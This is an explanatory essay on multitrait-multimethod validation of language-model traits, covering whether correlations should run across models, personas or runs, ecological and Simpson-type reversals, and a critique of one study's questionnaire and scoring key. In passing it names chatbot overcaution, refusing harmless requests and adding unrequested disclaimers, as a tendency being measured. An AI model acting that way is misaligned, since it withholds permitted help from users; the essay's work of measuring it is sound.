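# Units of analysis and definitions of method in multitrait-multimethod studies of language models

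## What a multitrait-multimethod study is, and what changes when the subject is a language model

A multitrait-multimethod study measures several traits by several methods and examines the correlations among all the scores to find out whether they depend on the trait being measured or the method used. A trait is the disposition that a score should reflect, such as agreeableness, caution or verbosity. A method is a way of obtaining a score, such as a questionnaire, a rating by acquaintances or a record of behavior. The design comes from the study of individual differences in psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959) named it and set out its rules in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, and both the name and the rules are still in use.

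Researchers have recently applied the design to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so they can answer a questionnaire, hold a conversation or rate another program's writing. In an early example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to 18 models and examined whether the scores for the same trait agreed. The formulas apply unchanged to language models, but two assumptions that psychologists seldom had to state do not carry over, one about what counts as an individual and one about what counts as a separate source of information.

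### Why agreement between two scores proves little

Suppose a hundred people fill in one questionnaire about caution and another about agreeableness, and the two sets of scores correlate at .60. (A correlation of 0 means the scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means one can be predicted exactly from the other.) Cautious people may tend to be agreeable, or some people may tick high numbers whatever the item says and so score high on both. We can't tell from this correlation alone which explanation is right.

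Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because it combines a particular content with a particular procedure, and both can affect the score. Method variance means systematic differences in scores that come from the method and not from the trait. One source is response bias, the tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one option label, regardless of content. Another is the halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of somebody rates that person higher on everything. Their example of a halo comes from the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, which is implausibly high for the qualities themselves.

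Method variance, unlike random error, repeats. Someone who favors the high end of the scale today will probably favor it next week, which makes the questionnaire look dependable. Campbell and Fiske therefore distinguish reliability, the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from validity, the agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. They regard these as regions of one continuum because two methods can be more or less independent.

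A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity when its correlations with measures of other traits are low enough. Psychologists had long attended to convergence but tended to neglect discrimination, although a test can fail on discrimination alone. The classic example of poor discrimination is a test of social intelligence. Its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and Campbell and Fiske point out that they correlated more strongly with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

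### The matrix and its criteria

To separate trait from method, a researcher needs at least two of each. The researcher correlates every score with every other and arranges the correlations in a square table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which has four kinds of entry.

| Entry | Trait | Method | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | same | same | the trait and the method together |
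| Convergent correlation | same | different | the trait, and any method variance that the two methods share |
| Heterotrait-monomethod correlation | different | same | a real relation between the traits, and method variance |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod correlation | different | different | a real relation between the traits, and any method variance that the two methods share |

Campbell and Fiske judge such a table by four criteria. First, the convergent correlations should differ from zero and be large enough to make further work worthwhile. Second, each should exceed the heterotrait-heteromethod correlations in its row and column, so the questionnaire's caution score should correlate more strongly with acquaintances' ratings of caution than with their ratings of agreeableness. Third, each should exceed the heterotrait-monomethod correlations, so the questionnaire's caution score should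 correlate more strongly with acquaintances' ratings of caution than with the questionnaire's agreeableness score. Fourth, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method supplies the scores. The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

The strictest comparison is with heterotrait-monomethod correlations. Campbell and Fiske thought that measures of individual differences usually fail it, and the published matrices they collected support this. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the four criteria and add a corollary that correlations between traits should have about the same average size under each method. They also point out that the observed correlations mix real relations with measurement error, and that the original rules include no formal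 test of the comparisons. Factor models are one later response to these problems.

### A matrix that passes and a matrix that fails

An invented case makes the criteria concrete. A researcher scores a hundred people for caution and agreeableness, once by questionnaire and once by acquaintances' ratings. Give every score a variance of 1 and divide that variance into a share *t* from the trait, a share *m* from the method, and random error. Let the two traits truly correlate at *ρ*, let each method add the same bias to both of its scores, and let the two methods have no bias in common. Then every entry follows:

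- reliability = *t* + *m*
- convergent correlation = *t*
- heterotrait-monomethod correlation = *ρt* + *m*
- heterotrait-heteromethod correlation = *ρt*

The matrix below is for *t* = .60, *m* = .20 and *ρ* = .25. Reliabilities are in parentheses and convergent correlations are in bold.

| | Questionnaire: caution | Questionnaire: agreeableness | Acquaintances: caution | Acquaintances: agreeableness |
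|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: caution | (.80) | | | |
| Questionnaire: agreeableness | .35 | (.80) | | |
| Acquaintances: caution | **.60** | .15 | (.80) | |
| Acquaintances: agreeableness | .15 | **.60** | .35 | (.80) |

The convergent correlations of .60 lie well above both .15 and .35, and the measures pass. (The criterion about patterns has no work to do here, because two traits yield only one correlation per method. It needs at least three traits.)

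Now exchange the shares, so that *t* = .20 and *m* = .60.

| | Questionnaire: caution | Questionnaire: agreeableness | Acquaintances: caution | Acquaintances: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: caution | (.80) | | | |
| Questionnaire: agreeableness | .65 | (.80) | | |
| Acquaintances: caution | **.20** | .05 | (.80) | |
| Acquaintances: agreeableness | .05 | **.20** | .65 | (.80) |

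The reliabilities are unchanged. With a hundred people, a correlation of .20 is just significant at the 5% level, and it exceeds .05, so the measures narrowly meet two criteria, but it is far below .65, so they clearly fail a third. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have seen reliable scores and a strong link between caution and agreeableness, although the true correlation is .25 and most of the observed link comes from a habit of answering.

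In real matrices, two different traits measured by the same method can correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren judged one another and also took a word-association test. Peer judgments of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while peer judgments of courtesy correlated at .13 with the word-association measure of courtesy.

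### What a study of people takes for granted

The best data Campbell and Fiske could find came from an assessment of clinical psychology students, and they analyzed ratings of 124 men. Each man was rated on 22 traits by himself, by three teammates who had lived with him for six days, and by the assessment staff. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammate ratings at .71, and self-ratings correlated with teammate ratings at .46. Campbell and Fiske gave more weight to the lower figure because the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own. Even in this favorable case, the ratings did not fully distinguish the traits. Self-rated assertiveness correlated with teammates' ratings of talkativeness at .48, slightly higher than with their ratings of assertiveness.

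They worried about whether the staff ratings were independent, but they had no need to worry about what counted as a case or whether there were 124 of them. Each student had his own history, and nobody could copy him or turn him into another man by instruction. His self-rating and his teammates' ratings were about the same person without the researcher having to arrange it. The sample still had to vary enough, because correlations will be weak in a group whose members hardly differ on a trait, however good the measures are.

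The data also came from clearly different sources. A teammate's general impression of a student could bias the teammate's ratings but not the student's own answers. Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to choose methods they had no prior reason to think shared method variance. Where the traits made that impossible, they advised varying the source of the data, the situation, the role of the observer and the scoring. In studies of people, a questionnaire, an acquaintance's rating and a record of observed behavior differ in most of these respects.

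### A subject that a researcher can copy, re-sample and recast

A model is one trained system with fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers query it in its default state unless they name a persona, a character assigned to the model in the prompt. A run is one sampled response or conversation from a given model and prompt. Runs differ because the model usually picks its words partly at random.

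A hundred copies of a model have the same weights, so they are hardly a hundred individuals. Querying one model a hundred times gives a better estimate of its average answer but doesn't add another model to the sample. A hundred personas give a hundred different profiles, but one set of weights produces them all. Researchers disagree about which of these corresponds to the student in the sample, and their studies differ accordingly.

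Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 questionnaire items to each of 25 models in 30 runs, averaged the runs, and correlated across the models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, correlated across personas, using 75 fictional characters and public figures in one dataset and 100 personas built from users' chat logs in each of two others. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied one model at a time and correlated across about 54 conditions that differed in the randomness setting, the random seed and the wording of the standing instructions. All three papers report correlations between self-description and behavior, but the differences among data points come from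 the models in the first, the personas in the second, and the settings, seeds and instructions in the third.

The number of data points does not show which unit of analysis to choose. Contreras had 30 answers per item from every model, but his sample size for comparing self-report with behavior was still 25. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares repeated queries to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations but still only one participant. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that higher-level units are not independent either, whether they are characters simulated on one model or different models. Contreras acknowledges this problem in his own sample, where several models come from the same developer and share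 training data and training recipes.

The researcher also has to decide which scores to pair. A student's questionnaire score and behavior score belong together because the same student produced them, but for a persona or a run, the researcher has to create that link. Serapio-García and colleagues generated 1,250 response profiles per model by combining short invented biographies with varied instructions, and reused each combination in both questionnaires so that the scores could be paired. Kocielnik and colleagues matched the settings of the two measurements. It is much less clear that matched settings amount to the same individual than that a student measured on two different days is the same student.

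### When all the sources may be generated text

The methods are also harder to keep distinct, because all of them may rely on generated text. A model's self-report consists of its generated answers to questions about its own tendencies, and in most studies so far, its behavior is generated text too. The rater may be an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs, in which case the ratings are also generated text, from a system with broadly similar training. LLM judges also have known biases, including a preference for long answers and for their own output.

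Sources can be closely related even when their formats differ considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the persona answers 18 questionnaire items, chooses among fixed options in 30 situations, and writes free answers to 18 prompts, which an LLM judge then scores. One answering model produces all three sets of responses, so any tendency of that model can affect all three.

In the failing matrix above, the biases of the two methods were uncorrelated. If such a habit made them correlate at .50, while *t* stayed at .20 and *m* at .60, every correlation between methods would rise by .30. The convergent correlations would rise from .20 to .50, which many researchers would consider publishable, although the trait would still account for only a fifth of the variance. The heterotrait-heteromethod correlations would rise from .05 to .35, so the gap between them and the convergent correlations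 would stay at .15. This is why Campbell and Fiske give more weight to the gap than to the size of the convergent correlation when methods are not fully independent.

This remedy catches only a bias that pushes all traits the same way. If a model's answers to the questionnaire, the scenarios and the free-response questions all follow the same stereotype of how an assertive character talks, they will agree on assertiveness specifically, and that agreement will look exactly like trait variance. In the dataset of characters and public figures, measures passed the three criteria that Zhang and colleagues checked (all but the one about patterns) in 68% of 360 tests. They argue, correctly, that a uniform response style would not produce this result, but they admit that the result cannot rule out a bias from the shared model.

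Using an LLM judge from another developer does not obviously solve the problem. Contreras barred his three judge models from rating models of their own provider and still found a suspicious pattern on a trait he calls responsiveness. Across the 25 models, self-report correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings, even though the judges' and human ratings correlated at .59 with each other. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a single test with *p* = .04 and no correction for the other comparisons, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Measures based on generated text also don't always agree. In the same study, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings of behavior was only .09, and questionnaire items in two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders even though they targeted the same tendencies. Two procedures that draw on one model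 can share a lot of method variance or almost none, so the labels "questionnaire" and "behavior" do not establish whether the procedures are independent, as they very nearly do with people.

Before collecting any scores, a researcher who wants to fill such a matrix for language models must therefore choose the unit of analysis, which is whatever supplies one data point to a correlation (a model, a persona or a run). The researcher must also choose which models or personas to include, how many runs go into each score, and whether paired scores come from the same conversation or from separate ones. They then need to decide what makes two procedures different methods, who or what does the rating, and which behavior to record. The remaining decisions are how to compute and test the correlations and, given all the earlier choices, what claim the correlations can support.

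## Choosing what the correlations run across: models, personas or runs

Suppose a researcher measures caution in language models with a questionnaire and a behavioral task, and the two scores correlate. Perhaps models that describe themselves as cautious also act cautiously. Perhaps one model acts cautiously whenever it plays a character who claims to be cautious. Or perhaps one model, given the same prompt many times, acts more cautiously in the conversations where it describes itself as more cautious than usual. Any of these can be true while the other two are false, so the researcher has to decide which claim the study should support and choose the unit of analysis to match.

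| Claim | One data point | What happens to the other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Models that report more caution act more cautiously | a model | average over personas and runs, or use only the default state |
| When one model plays many characters, those that report more caution act more cautiously | a persona | keep the model fixed and average over runs |
| One model acts more cautiously in conversations where it reports more caution | a run | keep the model and the persona fixed |

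A company that wants to use a questionnaire to pick the most cautious of ten models needs the model-level claim. Zhang and colleagues study personas that stand in for human users, so they need the persona-level claim and don't need the questionnaire to distinguish between models. The run-level claim matters to someone who hopes to use a model's answers early in a conversation to predict what it will do later in the same conversation.

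### One score in three parts

Imagine that many models each play many personas, with several runs per persona, and that every run yields a questionnaire score *X* and a task score *Y*. Each score is an overall mean plus three departures:

- *X* = *μ* + *M* + *P* + *R*
- *Y* = *μ′* + *M′* + *P′* + *R′*

*M* is the distance of the model's average from the overall mean. *P* is the distance of the persona's average from the average of the model that plays it, and *R* is the distance of the single run from the persona's average. The primed letters are the same quantities in the task.

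Departures from an average do not correlate with the average itself, so parts that belong to different levels are uncorrelated, and variances and covariances simply add up:

- Var(*X*) = Var(*M*) + Var(*P*) + Var(*R*), and likewise for *Y*
- Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*M*, *M′*) + Cov(*P*, *P′*) + Cov(*R*, *R′*)

The correlation at any level is that level's covariance divided by the square root of the product of its two variances. For models, this is Cov(*M*, *M′*) / √(Var(*M*) · Var(*M′*)). A researcher who instead puts every run of every persona of every model into one spreadsheet, and correlates the two columns, obtains the pooled correlation:

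- pooled correlation = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / √(Var(*X*) · Var(*Y*)) = *w*₁ · (model-level) + *w*₂ · (persona-level) + *w*₃ · (run-level)

Each weight is the level's share of the total variance. (If a level has different shares in the two methods, its weight is the square root of their product, and the three weights then add up to less than 1.)

In an invented example, both methods have a variance of 1 between models, 4 between personas and 1 between runs. The covariances between the methods are 0.1, 3.2 and 0, respectively.

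| Level | Variance in each method | Covariance | Correlation | Weight | Contribution to the pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0.1 | .10 | 1/6 | .02 |
| Persona | 4 | 3.2 | .80 | 4/6 | .53 |
| Run | 1 | 0 | .00 | 1/6 | .00 |
| Pooled | 6 | 3.3 | .55 | 1 | .55 |

No level has a correlation of .55. A reader who saw that figure in a paper about "language models" would probably conclude that a questionnaire can tell cautious models from incautious ones, but the relevant correlation, the one across models, is .10. The weights also depend on the study's design. A more varied set of personas gives the persona level more weight and moves the pooled value toward .80, even though the models are the same. Kocielnik and colleagues' conditions similarly mix levels, because a new random seed produces another run, while a new wording of the standing instructions is closer to a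 new persona.

The zero in the run row depends on the model answering the questionnaire in one conversation and doing the task in another. Random variation in the wording of the first conversation then cannot affect the second, so the run parts of the two scores are uncorrelated. If the model instead does both in one conversation and the run covariance rises to 0.5, the run-level correlation becomes .50 and the pooled correlation rises from .55 to .63 (3.8 divided by 6), even though the models, personas and instruments have not changed. Part of the increase might reflect a passing disposition that affects both scores, and part might come from the model keeping its later text consistent with its earlier text, but neither is evidence about differences among models or among personas.

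### Averages isolate a level only approximately

Researchers usually try to reach the level they want by averaging over the levels below it. This works, but slowly. If each model in the example plays ten personas, drawn afresh for that model, with one run each and separate conversations for the two methods, the model's average still contains a tenth of the persona variance and a tenth of the run variance. The covariance between the two sets of averages is 0.1 + 0.32 = 0.42, the variance is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, and the correlation is .28, nearly three times the true model-level value. With a hundred personas per model, the correlation is still .13.

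Comparisons between models are less distorted if every model plays the same ten characters. Any effect that a character has equally on all models' scores then cancels out, and the only remaining distortion comes from differences in how each model plays each character.

Variance at a lower level can also make a relation look weaker than it is. If the researcher stays within one model but gives each persona a single run per method, the correlation across personas is 3.2 / (4 + 1) = .64 instead of .80, because the run variance increases the denominator. If the researcher runs both methods in a single conversation, the correlation is 3.7 / 5 = .74, which is closer to .80 only because the numerator now includes covariance from the run level, not the persona level.

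The same arithmetic applies to every correlation in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, so the choice of what to correlate across can reverse a conclusion about validity. Suppose the example includes a second trait, agreeableness, with the same variances, and the questionnaire's caution and agreeableness scores correlate at .70 across models, .30 across personas and 0 across runs. Their pooled correlation is .32, which is below the pooled convergent correlation of .55, so the pooled matrix passes Campbell and Fiske's comparison of convergent with heterotrait-monomethod correlations. Across models, the matrix fails because the convergent correlation is .10 and the correlation between the two traits is .70. A habit of choosing high numbers could produce this pattern if the questionnaire's items were all scored in the same direction and the habit varied more between models than between personas.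 This is plausible because Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on a personality questionnaire to response bias.

### The same problem in census tables and psychology

The sociologist Robinson showed in 1950, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, that a correlation across groups can differ greatly from the correlation across the people in them. In the 1930 United States census, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at .946 across the Census Bureau's nine regions. Across individuals, being Black and being illiterate correlated at .203.

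The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changed sign, from −.619 across regions to .118 across individuals. Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, but immigrants themselves were more often illiterate than people born in the country (about 9.9% against 3.1%, by Robinson's table). Using smaller groups, states instead of regions, weakened the correlations with illiteracy, from −.619 to −.526 for foreign birth and from .946 to .773 for race.

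Sociologists at the time often had only group figures and used them in place of individual ones, an error later called the ecological fallacy. Using correlations across model averages to draw conclusions about the personas a model plays is the same error, with models in place of regions and personas in place of residents. Inferring from personas to models is also unreliable. If the model-level covariance in the example were −0.9, models that reported more caution would act much less cautiously, but the pooled correlation would still be positive, at .38.

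Robinson also gave the equation that connects the correlations. He solved it for the correlation between groups. Solved for the total correlation, it reads:

- total = *ηη′* · (between groups) + √(1 − *η*²) · √(1 − *η′*²) · (within groups)

Here *η*² and *η′*² are the shares of the two variables' variances that lie between groups. This formula gives the pooled correlation with two levels instead of three. In the example, 1/6 of each variance lies between models. The correlation is .10 between models and .64 within models when personas and runs are combined, so the total correlation is 1/6 × .10 + 5/6 × .64 = .55, as before.

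Knowing that the levels disagree does not settle which one to report. Simpson (1951) showed this in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* by telling two stories about the same numbers. In one story, the numbers describe 52 patients, some of whom receive a treatment. Among males, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated ones survive (62% and 57%). Among females, 12 of 27 and 2 of 5 survive (44% and 40%). The treatment seems to help both sexes slightly, but in the combined table half of the patients survive with or without it, because a larger share of the females received the treatment and a smaller share of them survived. Simpson thought that one could hardly reject a treatment that benefits both males and females, so in this story the separate tables are the ones to believe.

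The other story concerns a pack of cards that a baby has played with. The investigator wants to know whether court cards are more often red or black, and also notes which cards are dirty. The fractions are the same as for the patients. Red cards are more often plain than black ones among both the dirty cards and the clean ones, but the association vanishes in the whole pack. This time the combined table gives the sensible answer, because a pack has the same proportion of court cards in red and black regardless of which cards are dirty. Since the numbers are the same in both stories, the choice between combined and separate tables has to depend on the question asked.

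A pooled correlation is therefore sometimes appropriate for language models. Someone who receives texts from an unknown mixture of models and personas can use it to judge whether texts that score high on one measure also tend to score high on another, provided the study mixes models and personas in about the proportions found in practice. Few trait evaluations address this question.

### Ergodicity, and why a model is unlike a person here

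Psychologists have had a related argument about differences between people and changes within one person. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that analyses of differences between people apply to the individual only in the rare cases where a process meets strict conditions. They take these conditions from ergodic theory. If a process is ergodic, watching one member for a long time gives the same statistics as observing the whole population once.

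Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, reduce the conditions to two. The process must be stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for every member of the population. They illustrate a failure with an invented study of alcohol and anxiety. A drink reduces everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious on average than people who drink less. These differences in averages alone give the between-person correlation the opposite sign to the within-person correlation.

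Stationarity is hard to secure in people, who learn, tire and remember the last questionnaire. With a model it comes almost free. As long as each run starts from an empty conversation, and the provider leaves the weights and settings alone, the thousandth run has the same distribution as the first. (Within one long conversation this is no longer so, because earlier text affects later text.)

If all models had the same average on a trait, the variance between models would be zero, and there would be no model-level correlation to compute. Any study that compares models on a trait therefore assumes that the models are not homogeneous, so it has no grounds for applying its result to the runs of a single model. Homogeneity can also fail because correlations differ between models. In the example, a persona-level correlation of .80 could be the average of .95 in one model and .65 in another, and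 a researcher can find this out only by computing the correlation separately for each model before combining.

Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, accept that results from one level rarely transfer to the other, but they argue that a theory stated formally enough can have consequences for both, which researchers can check separately. For language models, one such theory might be that developers reward cautious self-descriptions and cautious conduct together, and that some developers do so more heavily than others. This theory would predict a positive correlation between the two across models, but it would not predict how they vary from run to run. A correlation at one level can then be evidence for the theory, and so indirectly for what the theory predicts at another level, but researchers can't infer the second correlation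 directly from the first. They can collect data across models, personas and runs within days, whereas a study of people would need months of diaries.

### What counts as an individual

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or whether its probability distribution over possible answers is a population and each response is one individual drawn from it. They note that published work has taken both views. Meyer and colleagues (2026) write that what constitutes a model individual "remains an open question". They refer readers to Sühr's paper and to *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn and colleagues, 2024), which discusses the requirements for using human psychological tests on language models.

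Meyer and colleagues treat the model as the individual. They gave each of 56 models one set of scores, with no persona and with the randomness setting at zero, so that each model always returned its most probable answer. Their reason is that a deployed model's default behavior matters most for its actual use. They counted an 8-billion-parameter model and its 70-billion-parameter sibling as two respondents because the two were trained separately, although such closely related models are hardly independent. The main advantage of treating the model as the individual is that a model has a clear identity. Anyone with the same weights can test the same individual again later, and the findings apply to something that people buy, regulate and use.

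But one can doubt that the default state should be privileged. Developers produce it by training the model further after it has learned to predict text, so it is itself a kind of character. Companies that build on a model also routinely give it standing instructions that change its behavior. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' questionnaire scores varied more over repeated testing than people's did and depended more on the input. They propose treating a model's traits as "distributed" across inputs rather than fixed.

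Averaging over personas is reasonable by analogy with people, who also behave differently at work and at home. Psychologists average over such situations and still treat the person as the unit of analysis. But averaging changes the measurement, because *M* in the decomposition above is the model's average over whatever personas the researcher chose. That average may differ from the model's default score, and the two could rank models differently. Nobody has drawn up an agreed list of situations to average over. For a claim about how a product behaves as delivered, the default state seems the better choice, because at least two laboratories can reproduce it.

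Other studies, including those by Serapio-García and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, count each persona as an individual and correlate across personas. One reason is that without personas, a model's answers may vary too little to correlate. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire without personas, most items received the same answer every time, even with the randomness setting at 1. Adding 100 short persona descriptions, such as one of a vegan who works in marketing and practices yoga, produced enough variation to analyze. A better reason is that a persona has recognizable content that a researcher can specify, repeat and carry from one method to another. In research on simulated users, the persona's behavior is also what the study is about.

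Correlations across personas are hard to interpret because the variation comes from the instructions to play each persona. Suppose an actor fills in a questionnaire as a hundred different characters and then improvises a scene as each of them. If the shy characters score low on extraversion and also speak little in their scenes, we learn that the actor has a consistent idea of shyness, but not whether the actor is shy, and we learn little about shy people. Sühr and colleagues similarly write that the effect of such instructions on a test's validity is unclear, even for humans.

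Sühr and colleagues' own data suggest that personas do not vary as people do. Human answers to the questionnaire fall into five groups of items, one per personality factor. The answers of the 100 personas did not, for any of the three language models tested. The five-factor model scored between .24 and .58 on a fit index where 1 is perfect and .95 is the conventional threshold. That threshold is demanding, since human answers to a comparable questionnaire reached only .71. The evidence comes from three 2023 language models and one list of personas, and Sühr and colleagues allow that the models Serapio-García and colleagues tested may have been better at simulating a human population. Still, it shows that researchers cannot assume a set of personas will behave statistically like a sample of people.

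The remaining position treats the model as a population of characters. It has some support in how these systems work, since the training text comes from very many people and each answer is one draw from many possible continuations. The position also fits the logic of test validation, which always takes place in a population. On this view, one model is enough for a study, and comparing two models is like comparing two countries.

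Treating each model as a population requires the researcher to show measurement invariance for each pair of models before comparing their averages, just as for a questionnaire translated into another language. Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The correlations of interest are then those within each model, in the *P* and *R* parts, and a correlation across model averages is what Robinson called an ecological correlation.

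The population view is hard to apply in a multitrait-multimethod study, which requires at least two measurements of the same case. A researcher can measure a model again by reusing its weights, and a persona by reusing its prompt, but an unprompted draw lasts only as long as its conversation. Sühr and colleagues treated each completed questionnaire as one respondent, fixing the answer to the first item and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. To give that respondent a behavioral task as well, a researcher would have to continue the conversation, with the questionnaire and all its answers still in the model's context. The two scores would then belong to the same individual, if it counts as one, but they would not come from separate occasions, and every result would include the run covariance that raised the pooled correlation from .55 to .63.

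## Using many models as the sample

To support a claim about differences between models, a researcher needs a panel of models, with one score per model for each trait and method. Questionnaire items and runs are easy to add, but a model that isn't closely related to one already in the panel is much harder to find, because few organizations train large models and most of them release several versions. Panels are therefore small, and the choice of models can affect the correlations considerably.

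### Assembling the panel

Contreras chose his 25 models, from 17 developers, to differ in size, country of origin, architecture and whether the weights were public. Before collecting data, he also committed to excluding any model that refused more than 40% of the items, gave identical answers in every run on more than 60% of them, or became unavailable. No model met any of these conditions. Setting such rules in advance is important because removing one odd model after seeing the scores can noticeably change a correlation based on 25 points.

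Contreras still changed the panel. He had planned to include Falcon 3 10B, K-EXAONE and Step-3.5-Flash but had trouble getting access, and he added GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash to balance the range of sizes within families. The count stayed at 25, but the panel lost three developers and gained three siblings of models it already included. Size variants are useful for studying how a trait changes with scale. For a correlation across models, a sibling usually adds less information than an unrelated model, so a researcher should either take one model per family or keep the siblings and account for family in the analysis.

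Even a model in its default state needs a prompt. Contreras presented each item in a fresh conversation, with the same short standing instruction for every model. Reasoning is harder to standardize, since some models write out long deliberations before they answer. Contreras gave these models a higher output limit. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, switched reasoning off in two models and set it to low in two others, so that all ten models would answer directly with a number. Either choice is defensible, but the setting should be the same for the questionnaire and the behavioral task, or the two scores will come from the model in different states. The language of the prompts should also stay fixed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts and found that a model's profile shifted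 with the language but remained recognizable.

Version dates matter because a provider can replace a model without changing its public name. Contreras collected the questionnaire answers between March 19 and 26, 2026, and the behavior samples between March 24 and 27, which left little time for such a change. He also published the identifiers he used to call the models, and some don't match the names in his paper. The identifier for "Gemini 3.1 Flash" ends in "flash-lite-preview", and the one for "Nova 2 Pro" ends in "nova-pro-v1:0". Someone repeating the study from the names alone might well test different models.

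Mixing generations of models can also produce misleading correlations. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2024 wrote more formally and models from 2026 more directly. In a panel containing both, any two measures sensitive to this change would correlate, even if they had nothing else in common.

### How many runs go into one score

Contreras averaged each item over 30 runs and then averaged the items belonging to a trait. To check stability, he computed the averages separately for runs 1–15 and runs 16–30. Across models, the two halves correlated at .965 for the least stable trait and .994 for the most stable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* runs from the reliability *r*₁ of a single run:

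- reliability of *k* runs = *k* · *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*₁)

Solving the formula for *r*₁ gives a reliability of about .65 for a single run on the least stable trait. With five runs, reliability would be .90, and with all 30 it is .98. Beyond five or ten runs per item, a researcher using this questionnaire would do better to spend the money on more models.

Setting the randomness to zero avoids repeated runs, but it measures a model's most probable answer rather than its average answer. A model that answers 4 with a probability of 55% and 2 with a probability of 45% has an average answer of 3.1, but it will always answer 4 when the randomness is off. Kriegmair and Wulff tried both procedures on word ratings. In all ten models, the average of five randomly sampled answers agreed better with human ratings than the most probable answer did, although the mean gain in correlation was only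 .032. Averaging seems the better default when the budget allows repeated runs.

### Contreras's questionnaire and its five factors

Earlier studies had found that models' questionnaire scores were poor predictors of their behavior, but those studies had used personality questionnaires written for people. Contreras wanted to rule out the human vocabulary as the explanation. He wrote 240 statements to be rated on a five-point scale, plus 60 scenarios, about things chatbots are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He then ran the 240 statements through an exploratory factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The analysis retained 100 items and yielded five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

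The analysis used the first 15 runs, which gave 375 rows, 15 for each of the 25 models. To avoid treating these as 375 independent cases, Contreras gave each row a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once. Equal weights reduce the nominal sample size to 25 but leave the correlations between items unchanged. These pooled correlations still mix differences between models with differences between runs. This does little harm here because every item had its own conversation, so run-to-run variation can weaken the correlations between items but can't create any.

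Contreras also tested this by averaging the 15 runs of each model, which left a table of 25 rows and 240 columns, and repeating the factor analysis. The factors hardly changed. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of factor loadings and equals 1 when they are proportional, was at least .990 for every factor, and 218 of the 240 items stayed with the same factor. The factors also replicated in the second half of the runs, with coefficients of at least .957. This replication shows that the models answer consistently, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so it doesn't show that other models would produce the same factors.

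The published scoring key gives a reason to doubt what the factors mean. Contreras wrote about half of the statements in reverse, so that agreeing with them would indicate less of a tendency. This should distinguish a real tendency from a habit of agreeing. Yet a model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 responsiveness items, and high on deference by disagreeing with all 26 deference items. On the other three factors, agreeing with any item raises the score. Some items also contradict each other. A model gains responsiveness points both by denying that it treats instructions as a starting point and by denying that it follows them exactly as stated.

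A habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of what the item says would produce scales like these. It would also produce negative correlations between scales where agreeing raises the score and scales where disagreeing does. The two strongest correlations between the factor scores, −.63 for responsiveness with boldness and −.64 for deference with guardedness, fit this pattern. The habit cannot be the whole explanation, since seven of the ten correlations between factors are weak. Contreras accepts that such a bias may inflate the scales' internal consistency, but he treats the factors as real dimensions of self-description. The scoring key seems a more serious problem than he acknowledges, because Meyer and colleagues found that models' psychological profiles are largely a measurement artifact.

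### The matrix against the Big Five

Contreras also gave every model the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire measuring the Big Five human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). He correlated his five factors with these traits and called the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix is unusual because both instruments are self-report questionnaires with the same five-point scale, and they measure different traits. So none of the 25 correlations is convergent in Campbell and Fiske's sense, although Contreras expected some related pairs, such as boldness and openness, to converge.

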